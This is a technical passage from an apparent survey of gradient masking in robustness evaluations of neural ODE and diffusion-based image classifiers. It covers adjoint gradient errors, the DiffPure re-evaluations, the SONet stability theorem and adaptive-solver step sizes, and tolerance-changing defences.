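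The drawback is memory use. *Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE* (Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues, 2020) compares the methods' resource use for a function $f$ with $N_f$ layers, $N_t$ accepted forward steps, $N_r$ backward steps and an average of $m$ attempts before an adaptive solver accepts a step. The last row is the paper's own method, which stores the accepted states and recomputes everything else.

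| Method | Memory grows with | Computation grows with | Uses the true forward states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through the solver | $N_f N_t m$ | $2N_f N_t m$ | yes |
| Adjoint | $N_f$ | $N_f(N_t+N_r)m$ | no |
| Adaptive checkpoint adjoint | $N_f+N_t$ | $N_f N_t(m+1)$ | yes |

With 4 layers, 50 steps and 2 attempts per step, the three memory figures are 400, 4 and 54 units. For the small networks in most neural ODE robustness papers, 400 units fits in memory, especially since an attacker can work on a few images at a time.

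The factor $m$ comes from the step-size search. An adaptive solver computes each trial step length from the previous length and its estimated error, so the length depends on the input. Software can differentiate through this dependence or treat the accepted lengths as constants. Zhuang and colleagues tested a direct method, using the PyTorch solver by Chen and colleagues, in which the gradient also passes through every rejected attempt. They warn that this long chain can make gradients vanish or explode. Their own method treats the accepted length as a constant and differentiates only the accepted step.

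Treating step lengths as constants leaves out the part of the gradient that comes from the input changing the step lengths. This part is small at a tight tolerance, where the output barely depends on step length, but it may not be at a loose one. Adaptive steps can also make the computed function uneven, which is a separate source of gradient masking and the main issue in the dispute over a network called SONet.

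### Why damping makes the adjoint unreliable

Solving an equation backwards in time turns damping into growth. The equation $dz/dt=-10z$ on $[0,1]$ shrinks the difference between any two solutions by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The backward solve magnifies differences by the same factor, so an error of 0.001 in $z(1)$ becomes an error of about 22 in the reconstructed $z(0)$, which makes the reconstruction useless if the true $z(0)$ was 1.

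The gradient is still accurate in this example because the Jacobian is $-10$ everywhere. The adjoint equation therefore gives $a(0)=e^{-10}a(1)$ whatever the state, and errors in $a$ itself decay during the backward solve. When $f$ is nonlinear, as in any useful network, the solver evaluates the Jacobian at the wrong states, so the gradient can be wrong.

One example is the ODE $dz/dt=-10\tanh(z)$ with $z(0)=1$, where $\tanh$ is a common activation function that levels off for large inputs. The true derivative of $z(1)$ with respect to $z(0)$ is about 0.00007. If the solver's value for $z(1)$ is too high by 0.001, integrating backward from it gives a starting value of 3.84 instead of 1, and the adjoint method returns a derivative of about 0.00105, 15 times too large.

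PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a uniform factor of 15 would not affect it. But the factor differs between features, and each pixel's gradient is a sum over many features. If some terms are 15 times too large and others are not, the sum can have the wrong sign, and PGD then changes that pixel in the wrong direction.

The same happens in any number of dimensions. If the flow shrinks distances by a factor of at least $e^{cT}$, the backward solve magnifies reconstruction errors by at least the same factor. Zhuang and colleagues derive an error formula that contains both the derivative of the flow and its inverse, and damping makes the inverse large. They show that the formula's leading term can vanish only if the solver has even order and the ODE block is the identity map.

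Stability-based defences aim for strong damping, which is also where the plain adjoint is least reliable. If a designer increases the damping and tests with the adjoint, robust accuracy may rise either because the defence works or because the attack has become weaker, and the tester cannot tell which from the accuracy alone. Comparing the $z(0)$ that the adjoint method reconstructs with the true $z(0)$, which the tester already has, is a useful check that takes almost no extra computation.

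### Measured errors and remedies

Zhuang and colleagues ran the van der Pol equation, a standard nonlinear oscillator, forwards and backwards with MATLAB's default adaptive solver, and the two trajectories visibly separated. In a second test, they used a convolution with a random 3-by-3 kernel as $f$ and an image as the starting state, and the backward solve did not return the original image.

They also measured the gradient error directly on $dz/dt=kz$ with loss $z(T)^2$, where the correct gradient with respect to $z(0)$ is $2z(0)e^{2kT}$. With Dopri5 at a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, the checkpoint method had a smaller error than both alternatives across the end times they tried. Because this equation is linear, its Jacobian is the same at every state. The test therefore leaves out errors from evaluating the Jacobian at the wrong state, and probably understates how large the adjoint's gradient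 error can be.

Their evidence from real networks is less direct. They turned a ResNet-18 into a neural ODE with the same number of parameters and trained it on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs. The adjoint reached a test error of 9.8% in about 18 hours, direct backpropagation 9.3% in more than 30 hours, and the checkpoint method about 5% in about 9 hours. Inaccurate reconstruction cannot fully explain these differences, because direct backpropagation reconstructs nothing and its error was almost as high as the adjoint's. Zhuang and colleagues attribute that error to the rejected solver steps in its backpropagation chain. The training setups also differed. The checkpoint network was trained with a lower-order solver than the other two, and direct backpropagation used smaller batches to fit in memory.

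There are several remedies, and they do not all fix the same problem:

- **ANODE**, which Gholami and colleagues proposed in 2019, divides the time interval into a fixed number of steps and differentiates those. Zhuang and colleagues point out that this makes it equivalent to an ordinary network with shared weights, and that it gives up the error control of an adaptive solver. In their table it reached 6.8% error on CIFAR-10.
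- **The adaptive checkpoint adjoint** keeps the adaptive solver. On the way back it restarts each step from the stored state, so reconstruction errors never accumulate.
- **MALI** uses a solver that can run backwards exactly. *MALI* (2021) explains that the ordinary adjoint's backward path misses the forward path because both solves make unavoidable numerical errors.
- **The seminorm adjoint** of Kidger and colleagues changes how the backward solver measures error. It ignores errors in the integral for the weight gradients, which do not feed back into the solution, and so takes fewer steps. This makes the adjoint faster but does not repair the reconstruction.

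MALI's solver tracks a velocity $v$ next to the state. For dynamics that do not depend on time, one step is

$$k=z+\tfrac h2 v,\qquad v'=2f(k)-v,\qquad z'=k+\tfrac h2 v'$$

Given $z'$ and $v'$, the same three equations yield $k$, then $v$, then $z$, so the solver doesn't have to store earlier values. Strong damping causes trouble here too. On $dz/dt=-10z$ with $h=0.01$, each step correctly multiplies one component of the pair $(z,v)$ by 0.905 but multiplies another by $-1.105$. Any error in the second component therefore grows more than 20,000-fold over 100 steps of the forward solve. This makes the basic form of the method a poor choice for the networks that most need an accurate gradient.

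An attacker with limited memory can also use plain checkpointing, which stores some of the states and recomputes the steps between them. According to *Efficient, Accurate and Stable Gradients for Neural ODEs*, these schemes store about $\sqrt n$ states for a computation of length $n$, and their running time grows as $n\log n$. They return the same gradient as full backpropagation.

### Which gradient the robustness papers used

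The reconstruction problem does not arise for TisODE, because Yan and colleagues backpropagated through fixed Euler steps. Kang and colleagues originally used the adjoint for SODEF, according to Lee and Kim (2023) in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. Lee and Kim attacked SODEF again with backpropagation and found it less robust than it had appeared with the adjoint.

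In *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) present a stability-based defence called Zubov-Net, which they say can be trained by either route. They report the attack's software library, loss and number of iterations (ten), but not which route it used. They ran Dopri5 at a tolerance of 0.1 for training and 0.001 for validation. The choice of route could matter a good deal at such loose tolerances, since a forward error of 0.001 was enough to spoil the gradient in the $\tanh$ example.

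### The case of DiffPure

The clearest evidence that the choice of gradient can change a published result comes from diffusion models, which are closely related to neural ODEs. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. Its denoising process follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE), a differential equation with fresh random noise at every step. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used such a model as a defence called DiffPure. It adds noise to the incoming image to drown out the attacker's perturbation, solves the denoising equation to recover a clean image, and passes that image to an ordinary classifier.

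The solver takes about 100 steps, each a full pass through a large network, so storing all the intermediate values for backpropagation would have taken too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used an SDE version of the adjoint method. To handle the randomness, they averaged each gradient over 20 noise draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). On 512 CIFAR-10 images at radius 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size in their comparison.

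Nie and colleagues checked the attack in two ways, neither of which could expose a reconstruction error. They first compared the adjoint gradient with the correct one on a one-dimensional example with Gaussian data. The error shrank with the step size, as it should. But the denoising equation is linear in that example, so its Jacobian does not depend on the state, and the adjoint would give the right gradient even if it reconstructed the states wrongly. The second check was the query-only Square attack, which left 85.42% accuracy. The gradient attack did more damage, so DiffPure passed the test for sign 2. Nie and colleagues concluded that DiffPure was insensitive to gradient masking, but the comparison shows only that the adjoint gradient was better than no gradient.

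Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint with a surrogate process. The attacker removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps (0.005 instead of 0.001), which fit in memory, and backpropagates through those. The defence itself still uses the 0.001 steps. The surrogate's gradient is also inexact, but under 200 PGD steps with EOT it reduced accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% for the adjoint. A coarser surrogate with steps of 0.025 left accuracy at 62.93%, so the quality of the approximation matters. The choice of attack also matters, since AutoAttack with the better surrogate left accuracy at 63.60%.

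The SDE comparison changes the step size along with the gradient method. The noise-free version of the same defence, which denoises by solving an ODE, gives a cleaner test. Lee and Kim could run full backpropagation on it with the same steps of 0.01 that the defence and the adjoint used, so only the gradient method changed. Accuracy fell from 70.47% with the adjoint to 35.96% with full backpropagation.

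Nie and colleagues had also tested an ODE version with the adjoint and reported only 39.86% under AutoAttack, which does not fit neatly with the results above. Their steps were ten times shorter, which would make the adjoint more accurate and may explain the discrepancy, although the attacks differed too. They took the gap between this figure and the SDE version's 70.64% as a sign that the SDE's randomness protects the classifier. With Lee and Kim's better gradients, the gap is 11 points instead of 31, so much of the apparent protection came from a weak attack.

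Nobody has determined why the adjoint did so badly on the SDE version. Nie and colleagues reported that robust accuracy barely changed when they cut the step size by another factor of ten, which is hard to reconcile with plain discretisation error.

Later attacks confirmed the drop. *DiffAttack* (2023) backpropagated through the denoising process in segments, added a loss on the intermediate images, and got 46.88%. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient by checkpointing and reported 45.83% for a version of DiffPure with 100 denoising steps.

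Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found errors in the checkpointing code. A common SDE library rounds the time points, so code that overlooks this evaluates the denoising network at slightly different times in the backward pass than in the forward pass. Some attacks also averaged over too few noise draws. With these problems fixed, ten attack steps lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an earlier study that used up to 100 steps.

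Kassis and colleagues also objected to judging a random defence by a single run, because an attacker can often submit the same image again. They counted an image as robust only if all ten purified copies were classified correctly. Under this rule, 36.91% of images were robust to an earlier full-gradient attack and 17.19% to theirs. If the defence takes a majority vote over the ten copies, the robust share is 39.45%.

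| Attack on DiffPure (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Classifier | Robust accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, adjoint | WideResNet-28-10 | 70.64% | Nie and colleagues |
| PGD, adjoint | WideResNet-28-10 | 74.38% | Lee and Kim |
| PGD, surrogate | WideResNet-28-10 | 46.84% | Lee and Kim |
| Segment-wise backpropagation, extra loss | WideResNet-28-10 | 46.88% | *DiffAttack* |
| Corrected full gradient, all of 20 copies must be right | WideResNet-28-10 | 30.86% | Kassis and colleagues |
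| Corrected full gradient, all of 10 copies must be right | WideResNet-70-16 | 17.19% | Kassis and colleagues |
| Corrected full gradient, majority of 10 copies | WideResNet-70-16 | 39.45% | Kassis and colleagues |

The last three rows use different rules for success, so the gradient alone does not explain their difference from the first row. The fall from about 70% to about 47% is the better estimate of how much the adjoint gradients overstated robustness, and it puts the defence below adversarial training, which it had previously outperformed.

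A missing gradient can overstate robustness even more than an inaccurate one. MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, starts from pure noise and uses the input image only to steer the denoising. The steering signal is itself a gradient, so an attack has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software does not do by default. The original evaluation reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivatives and reduced it to 2.73% under a worst-case rule and 25.78% under majority vote. *TARO* (2026) likewise requires an attack on any purifier that runs its own optimisation to keep the second-order terms along the whole inner trajectory. DEQs pose a related problem, because the attacker must choose between the implicit gradient and one unrolled from the solver's iterations.

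Practice has improved unevenly. *NADD* (2026) calls adjoint gradients inexact but still describes the surrogate as the most precise approximation, although checkpointing could already provide exact gradients. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on web pages that AI agents process as images, passes the gradient exactly through every denoising step. Even with exact gradients, extending the attack to 180 iterations lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points, which is sign 4.

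## SONet and the effect of adaptive step sizes

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2022) designed a neural ODE to be stable and found that it was more robust than an adversarially trained network under PGD. They then ran two more attacks, which removed nearly all of its robustness, and concluded that gradient masking explained most of the original result. They attributed the masking to the solver's adaptive step sizes, but other researchers have since disputed this explanation. They first posted the work in 2020 as *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*.

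### The skew-symmetric block

Their network, SONet (short for stabilized neural ODE network), consists of blocks that each evolve two sets of features together:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\sigma(W_2 z-\gamma x),\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=\sigma(W_1 x-\gamma z),\qquad W_2=-W_1^\top$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function and $\gamma$ is a small damping factor. In the feature-extracting blocks, $x$ and $z$ both start as copies of the block's input, and the output is $z(T)$. In these blocks, $W_1$ is a convolution and $W_2$ reuses its kernel, so each block has half as many weights as an ordinary residual block.

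Tying the weights in this way makes the combined weight matrix skew-symmetric, meaning that it equals minus its own transpose:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-W_1^\top\\ W_1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^\top=-A$$

Without $\sigma$ and $\gamma$, the combined state $u=(x,z)$ would follow $du/dt=Au$, which is a rotation. Rotations preserve distances, so a perturbation would neither grow nor shrink.

Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, had already proposed skew-symmetric blocks, but their purpose was to stop signals from exploding or dying out in very deep networks. They also warned against heavy damping, because it erases the differences between inputs that the classifier needs.

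### What the stability theorem covers

The theorem of Huang and colleagues assumes that $\sigma$ is strictly increasing and $\gamma$ is positive and small. Its conclusion is Lyapunov stability, meaning that for every $\delta>0$ there is an $\varepsilon>0$ such that inputs less than $\varepsilon$ apart give outputs less than $\delta$ apart, whatever the end time $T$. The theorem gives no value for $\varepsilon$, so even a correct proof would not rule out an attack at 8/255.

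The proof starts from the Jacobian $D(A-\gamma I)$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of $\sigma$ at the current state. The Jacobian has the same eigenvalues as $D^{1/2}(A-\gamma I)D^{1/2}$, and their real parts are all negative. The proof assumes that this is sufficient for stability and concludes that $\|u(t)\|\le\|u(0)\|$ at all times.

The statement about the eigenvalues is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Eigenvalues with negative real parts guarantee stability for a linear equation with a constant matrix. In a SONet block the slopes in $D$ change as the state moves, and *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* (2026) notes that for such equations negative real parts at every point are not enough. *Contractivity of neural ODEs* (2024) makes the same point about Jacobians of this form, a changing diagonal matrix times a fixed weight matrix. The conclusion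 also concerns the length of a single state, whereas robustness depends on the difference between two states. These behave alike in a linear equation, because the difference between two solutions is itself a solution, but they need not in a nonlinear one.

The problem appears in a block with one feature, $W_1=1$, $\gamma=0.01$ and a leaky ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. This block meets all the theorem's conditions. An input of 1 gives the starting state $(1,1)$, which has length 1.41. At first $x$ barely changes, because the leaky ReLU shrinks its negative rate of change a hundredfold, while $z$ grows at a rate of nearly 1. By $t=1$ the state is about $(0.98,1.98)$, with length 2.21, which is above the proof's upper bound of 1.41. The real parts of the eigenvalues are about $-0.005$ throughout.

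The gap between two inputs also grows. An input of 1.1 produces the same trajectory scaled up by 10%, so inputs that start 0.1 apart produce outputs about 0.2 apart. With a weight of 10, the output gap is about 0.9.

A bound that does hold uses the logarithmic norm $\mu_2$, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix's symmetric part, $\tfrac12(M+M^\top)$. It measures how fast a gap can grow at a given moment, whereas the eigenvalues of $M$ itself describe only the long-run behaviour if $M$ stays constant. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025) gives the resulting limit on growth over one unit of time for a neural ODE with a fixed weight matrix:

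$$\text{growth}\;\le\;\exp\Big(\max_D\,\mu_2(DA)\Big)$$

where $D$ runs over all combinations of slopes that the activation function allows. If all slopes are equal, a skew-symmetric $A$ gives $\mu_2=0$ and no growth. Unequal slopes break the symmetry. In the one-feature block, with the damping included, the bound is 1.63, and the gap between the two combined states grows by a factor of 1.56. *Structure preserving deep learning* (2020) likewise warns that the growth rate can be positive even when the weight matrix is skew-symmetric.

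The theorem's statement can be rescued by a different argument, at least when $\sigma(0)=0$, as it is for leaky ReLU. Let $v=(A-\gamma I)u$ be the input to the activation function and let $S$ be the integral of $\sigma$ from zero. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_i S(v_i)=\sigma(v)^\top(A-\gamma I)\,\sigma(v)=-\gamma\,\|\sigma(v)\|^2$$

because the skew-symmetric part cancels. The sum plays the role of an energy that falls until the state comes to rest, and the only resting state is $u=0$. Every trajectory therefore ends at the same point, which satisfies the theorem but also erases the differences between classes. Stability over unlimited time is the wrong target for a classifier that reads the state at a fixed $T$. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) instead measures how much a small perturbation can grow by the end time, which is what an attacker exploits.

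In their experiments, Huang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0, which the theorem excludes. The energy then stays constant, and states circulate without settling. With $\tanh$, another strictly increasing activation function, the theorem's conclusion is false at $\gamma=0$. In a block with one feature, wider orbits take longer to complete, so two states that start close together drift out of step until they are on opposite sides of the orbit. This example does not arise for leaky ReLU, which SONet used, but the theorem still does not cover the networks that Huang and colleagues attacked. Huang, Yu and colleagues' conference slides for *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized Neural ODE Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* also show a normalisation layer in the feature-extracting blocks, which the theorem's equations do not include.

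### High scores under PGD, low scores under CW and SPSA

Huang and colleagues started from a ten-layer ResNet. In SONet, they replaced every residual block, the first convolution and the final classifier with skew-symmetric ODE blocks. In a second network, SOBlock, they replaced only the first convolution. They trained both networks only on clean CIFAR-10 images, using the Dopri5 solver at a tolerance of 0.1. The baselines were ordinary ten-layer ResNets adversarially trained with TRADES, using two different weights for the robustness penalty. All attacks in the table use a radius of 0.031, or about 8/255.

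| Network (64 channels) | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-1,000 | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| ResNet10, TRADES, weight 6 | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |
| ResNet10, TRADES, weight 1 | 82.74% | 37.64% | 35.78% | 35.78% | 69.97% |

CW finds an adversarial example for every test image against SOBlock, so accuracy under PGD-20 alone overstates its robustness. Without adversarial training, SOBlock is 17 points more accurate than the more robust TRADES network under PGD-20 and 15 points more accurate on clean images.

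SONet and SOBlock show sign 2, because SPSA lowers their accuracy more than PGD does even though it has no access to gradients. The TRADES networks show the expected order, with accuracy at least 20 points higher under SPSA than under PGD. The SPSA attack was fairly weak, with 20 iterations of 32 random samples each, so the 11.68% accuracy under SPSA is probably too high, as the CW result confirms. SONet's 11.20% under CW may be too high for the same reason.

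Running PGD for longer would have shown that SONet's robustness was overstated, because its accuracy falls 37 points between 20 and 1,000 steps (sign 4). SOBlock's accuracy falls only seven points, so a longer run would not have revealed its weakness. A tester who checked only whether the attack had levelled off could easily have believed the remaining 55.43%.

SOBlock outperforms SONet under PGD, which is also evidence against the stability explanation. If stability were the cause, SONet should be more robust because it is fully stabilised, whereas every layer after SOBlock's first block is an ordinary convolutional layer that can amplify a perturbation. Gradient masking doesn't imply that SONet should do better, because every gradient must pass through the first block to reach the pixels, and one block with unreliable gradients is enough to weaken the attack.

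### How a perturbation moves the solver's steps

Dopri5 evaluates $f$ six times per step and combines the results into two estimates of the next state, one of fourth and one of fifth order. If the estimates $y_1$ and $\hat y_1$ agree closely, the step was probably accurate. The solver computes

$$\text{err}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\frac{y_{1i}-\hat y_{1i}}{\text{sc}_i}\right)^2},\qquad \text{sc}_i=\text{tol}+\text{tol}\cdot\max(|y_{0i}|,|y_{1i}|)$$

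where $y_0$ is the state before the step and tol is the tolerance. If err is at most 1, the solver accepts the step, and otherwise it discards the result and tries again from $y_0$. Either way, the next step length it tries is

$$h_{\text{new}}=h\cdot\min\big(10,\;\max(0.2,\;s\cdot\text{err}^{-1/5})\big)$$

with a safety factor $s$ of, for example, 0.9. An error of 4 leads to a retry at 68% of the length, and an error of 0.5 leads to a next step about 3% longer.

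This test is very lenient at a tolerance of 0.1. For features of size 1, sc is 0.2, so the solver accepts a step even when the two estimates typically differ by 0.2 per feature.

The attacker's perturbation enters through $y_0$. It changes all six evaluations of $f$, and with them err and the length of the next step. The computed output $\Phi$ therefore depends on the starting state in two ways:

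$$\frac{d z_{\text{out}}}{d z(0)}=\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial z(0)}+\sum_k\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{d h_k}{d z(0)}$$

Even an attack that differentiates through the step lengths, instead of treating them as constants, cannot account for changes in which steps the solver accepts or rejects. When a perturbation pushes err past 1, the solver rejects the step and takes a different sequence of steps, so the output jumps slightly, and no derivative captures this jump. SPSA compares actual outputs, so it picks up both the jumps and the effect of changing step lengths.

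Huang and colleagues recorded how the solver's steps changed while PGD attacked an ordinary neural ODE (ODENet). At a tolerance of 0.1, the solver crossed the interval from 0 to 1 in two steps. The boundary between them was at 0.262 after one PGD iteration, 0.253 after 100 and 0.244 after 1,000. At a tolerance of 0.01, the first boundary moved from 0.155 to 0.149. At 0.001, it moved from 0.097 to 0.094, and by the thousandth iteration the solver needed a fourth step. In their slides, they conclude that the shifting steps confound the gradients that PGD uses, and that a tighter tolerance weakens the effect.

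These measurements confirm that the attack changes the steps, but they don't measure the resulting error in the gradient. A shift of 0.018 spread over 1,000 iterations is very small per iteration. Showing that the shift matters would require comparing the attack's gradient with the measured change in the output.

### A separate network for every solver

The main evidence against adaptive steps is a comparison of solvers. Huang and colleagues ran it on a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, again replacing the first layer with a skew-symmetric block. The fixed-step solvers, Euler and RK4, covered the whole interval in a single step of length 1.

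| Network and solver | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOBlock, Euler | 94.41% | 0% | 0% |
| SOBlock, RK4 | 92.06% | 0% | 0% |
| SOBlock, Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22% | 71.20% | 63.20% |
| SOBlock, Dopri5, tolerance 0.01 | 93.98% | 64.66% | 46.40% |
| SOBlock, Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32% | 63.87% | 46.20% |
| ODENet, Euler | 87.04% | 0% | 0% |
| ODENet, RK4 | 87.78% | 0% | 0% |
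| ODENet, Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 87.41% | 42.69% | 13.14% |
| ODENet, Dopri5, tolerance 0.01 | 87.46% | 37.20% | 8.36% |
| ODENet, Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 87.54% | 36.19% | 7.75% |

With two other adaptive solvers, Bosh3 and adaptive Heun, SOBlock's accuracy under PGD-20 was between 57.68% and 67.06%. Every network with an adaptive solver resisted PGD to some degree, while every network with a fixed-step solver failed completely. The skew-symmetric design can't be the cause of this difference, since it gave no protection with fixed steps and the plain ODENets, which lack it, show the same difference.

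However, each row is a separately trained network, so the solver affected the weights as well as the attack's gradients. The fixed-step networks could score 0% because they gave PGD clean gradients, or because training with a single large step made them more fragile. In either case, the true robustness could be close to zero in every row.

The comparison also changes the solver's accuracy along with its adaptivity. One Euler step of length 1 can be a very poor approximation to the differential equation, and it isn't stable either. Haber and Ruthotto require $|1+h\lambda|\le1$ for every eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the Jacobian. When $\gamma=0$, all the eigenvalues lie on the imaginary axis, and any nonzero one violates this condition. An eigenvalue of $3i$, for example, gives a growth factor of 3.16 per step of length 1. A fixed-step solver with, say, 20 short steps would have been accurate without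 being adaptive, and would have separated the effect of accuracy from that of adaptivity.

The tolerance affects accuracy less than the masking theory would predict. Tightening it from 0.1 to 0.001 cuts the error the solver accepts by a factor of 100, and should reduce the distortion from changing step sizes by a similar amount. SOBlock's accuracy under PGD-20 falls only from 71.20% to 63.87%, and hardly changes between 0.01 and 0.001. With Bosh3, accuracy is highest at 0.01. If changing step sizes fully explained the robustness, accuracy at the tightest tolerance should be much closer to the 0% of the fixed-step solvers.

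CW's success is another difficulty for the step-size explanation, because CW's gradients pass through the same solver as PGD's. By the chain rule, the pixel gradient is the gradient of the loss with respect to the class scores, multiplied by the network's Jacobian. Changes in the solver's steps distort the Jacobian, which both attacks share, while the attacks differ in their loss and search method. Huang and colleagues describe CW's loss as giving more robust gradients, which suggests that part of the problem is the vanishing gradient of the cross-entropy loss in very confident networks. They trained the networks for 350 epochs without weight decay, which makes extreme confidence more likely. If they computed gradients with the adjoint method, the backward solver's error tolerance would also have been larger than such a small gradient.

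The CW and SPSA results establish masking whatever its source. The adaptive steps are a plausible cause, but the experiments don't isolate them. Three inexpensive tests on a single trained SOBlock would help:

- record the steps that Dopri5 takes on the clean image, keep them fixed during the attack, and then run the adversarial image through the normal solver
- replace the cross-entropy loss in PGD with the CW loss and change nothing else
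- compare the gradient with small measured changes in the output, at each tolerance.

If the first test brought accuracy to zero, the moving steps would be to blame. If only the second did, the loss would be.

Huang and colleagues put "might be" in their title, but their conclusion attributes the robustness of ODE-based networks in general mainly to adaptive solvers. That is too broad, since Yan and colleagues, for instance, used fixed Euler steps for TisODE. Other researchers have proposed deliberately varying the tolerance as a defence.

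### The time-horizon reply

In *Improving Neural ODEs via Knowledge Distillation*, Chu, Wei and colleagues (2022) disputed the masking explanation. They argued that the robustness comes from the time horizon, the length of the interval over which the solver runs, and that a longer horizon makes a neural ODE more robust.

Their main aim was better accuracy on clean images, which they pursued with knowledge distillation. A trained ResNet acts as teacher, and the neural ODE learns to match its class probabilities as well as the correct labels. The probabilities carry more information than a label, for example that a picture of a cat looks a little like a dog. The training loss is

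$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{labels}}+\lambda\,\tau^2 L_{\text{teacher}}$$

with $\lambda=0.9$. The temperature $\tau$ divides the class scores before they become probabilities, and a higher value spreads the probabilities more evenly. Distillation raised clean accuracy with end time 1 from 63.45% to 88.03% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.36% to 93.53% on SVHN.

The argument against masking rests on a neural ODE with end time 1 and no distillation. It was less robust than a ResNet even though it used Dopri5, so Chu and colleagues concluded that Dopri5 was not the source of robustness. This is a fair objection to the claim that an adaptive solver alone produces high PGD scores, since the ODENets of Huang and colleagues kept 36% to 43% accuracy under PGD-20 with the same solver and end time. But it does not rule out masking in networks with longer end times. A longer run gives the solver more step sizes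 to choose and more chances to reject a step, so masking would also make PGD weaker as the end time grows.

The evidence that a longer horizon by itself improves robustness is mixed. Among distilled networks on CIFAR-10, those with end time 100 resisted attacks up to a radius of 20/255, and those with end time 1 only up to 8/255. But Chu and colleagues trained the first group with the Adam optimiser and the second with stochastic gradient descent, so the horizon was not the only difference. Without distillation, the network with end time 100 was still less robust than a ResNet. On SVHN, even the distilled network with end time 100 was no more robust than a ResNet.

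They also trained a network with end time 500 and no distillation, and attacked it only with PGD. Its accuracy was 69.94% on clean images, 25.07% at 8/255, 23.60% at 12/255, 21.29% at 16/255 and 20.24% at 20/255. They read the last figure as strong robustness, but it looks more like sign 3, because accuracy drops by less than five points while the radius grows two and a half times. By comparison, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Amini and colleagues lost 37 points between 8/255 and 16/255.

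An earlier result makes masking even more likely. In their 2020 paper, Chu and colleagues tested a Dopri5 network that is probably the same one, since it has the same end time of 500 and its clean accuracy matches to two decimal places. After 40 PGD steps of 0.01, its accuracy was 59.15% at 8/255 and 49.53% at 20/255. The reply's attack lowered accuracy much further with steps less than half that size (1/255), taking only ten at 8/255 and 24 at 20/255. Unless the two papers scaled the pixels differently, this suggests that the network's gradients are reliable only over very short distances, and that the original 40-step attack overshot.

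The reply used only two attacks, PGD and MI-FGSM, a variant that adds momentum to the gradient steps. Both follow the cross-entropy gradient through Dopri5, so they share the disputed weakness. The reply left out CW and SPSA, the attacks that had broken SOBlock. Omitting CW matters especially for the distilled networks, because Carlini and Wagner developed it partly to break an earlier defence based on distillation. That defence inflated the class scores until the cross-entropy gradient vanished. Distillation from an ordinary ResNet need not have this effect, but a CW attack would have shown whether it did.

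The journal version, *Improving neural ordinary differential equations via knowledge distillation* (2024), adds two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and Food-101. Its abstract still attributes the gain in robustness to distillation and a longer horizon.

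## Defences that change the solver's tolerance

Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues proposed using the solver as a defence in *On the Robustness to Adversarial Examples of Neural ODE Image Classifiers* (2019), before Huang and colleagues posted their suspicion that adaptive solvers mislead PGD. Carrara and colleagues found that PGD succeeds less often when a neural ODE runs at a looser error tolerance. The tolerance is a solver setting, not a trained weight, so a defender can change it after training or even pick a new value for every image. The same group built a detector based on this idea in 2021 and tested it against a better-informed attacker in 2022.

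### Why a mismatch weakens an attack

The tolerance determines which steps the solver takes, so each tolerance gives a slightly different function from image to label. An attacker fits the perturbation to one of these functions, but the defender may then run another.

Take $dz/dt=z$ on $[0,1]$, and suppose the classifier assigns the label "cat" when $z(1)$ is above 1. Euler's method multiplies the starting value by 2.594 with 10 steps and by 2.653 with 20, so the decision boundary is at $z(0)=0.386$ with 10 steps and at 0.377 with 20. An attacker who lowers a cat's starting value from 0.5 to 0.385 fools the 10-step solver, but the 20-step solver computes 1.02 and still gets the label right. Lowering the value to 0.376 would fool both, and that change is only about 8% larger.

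A mismatch therefore hurts most when the attack stops as soon as it crosses the boundary. The full Carlini and Wagner attack, from which the CW loss comes, does almost exactly that. It has no fixed radius and instead looks for the smallest change that works:

$$\min_{x'}\;\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\,\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big)$$

Here $Z_i$ is the score of class $i$, $t$ is the wrong class the attacker wants, and a search tunes the weight $c$. The margin $\kappa$ sets how far class $t$ must lead. With $\kappa=0$, any lead is enough, so the rest of the search shrinks the change to the image, and the resulting image is right next to the boundary.

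### The first PGD tests

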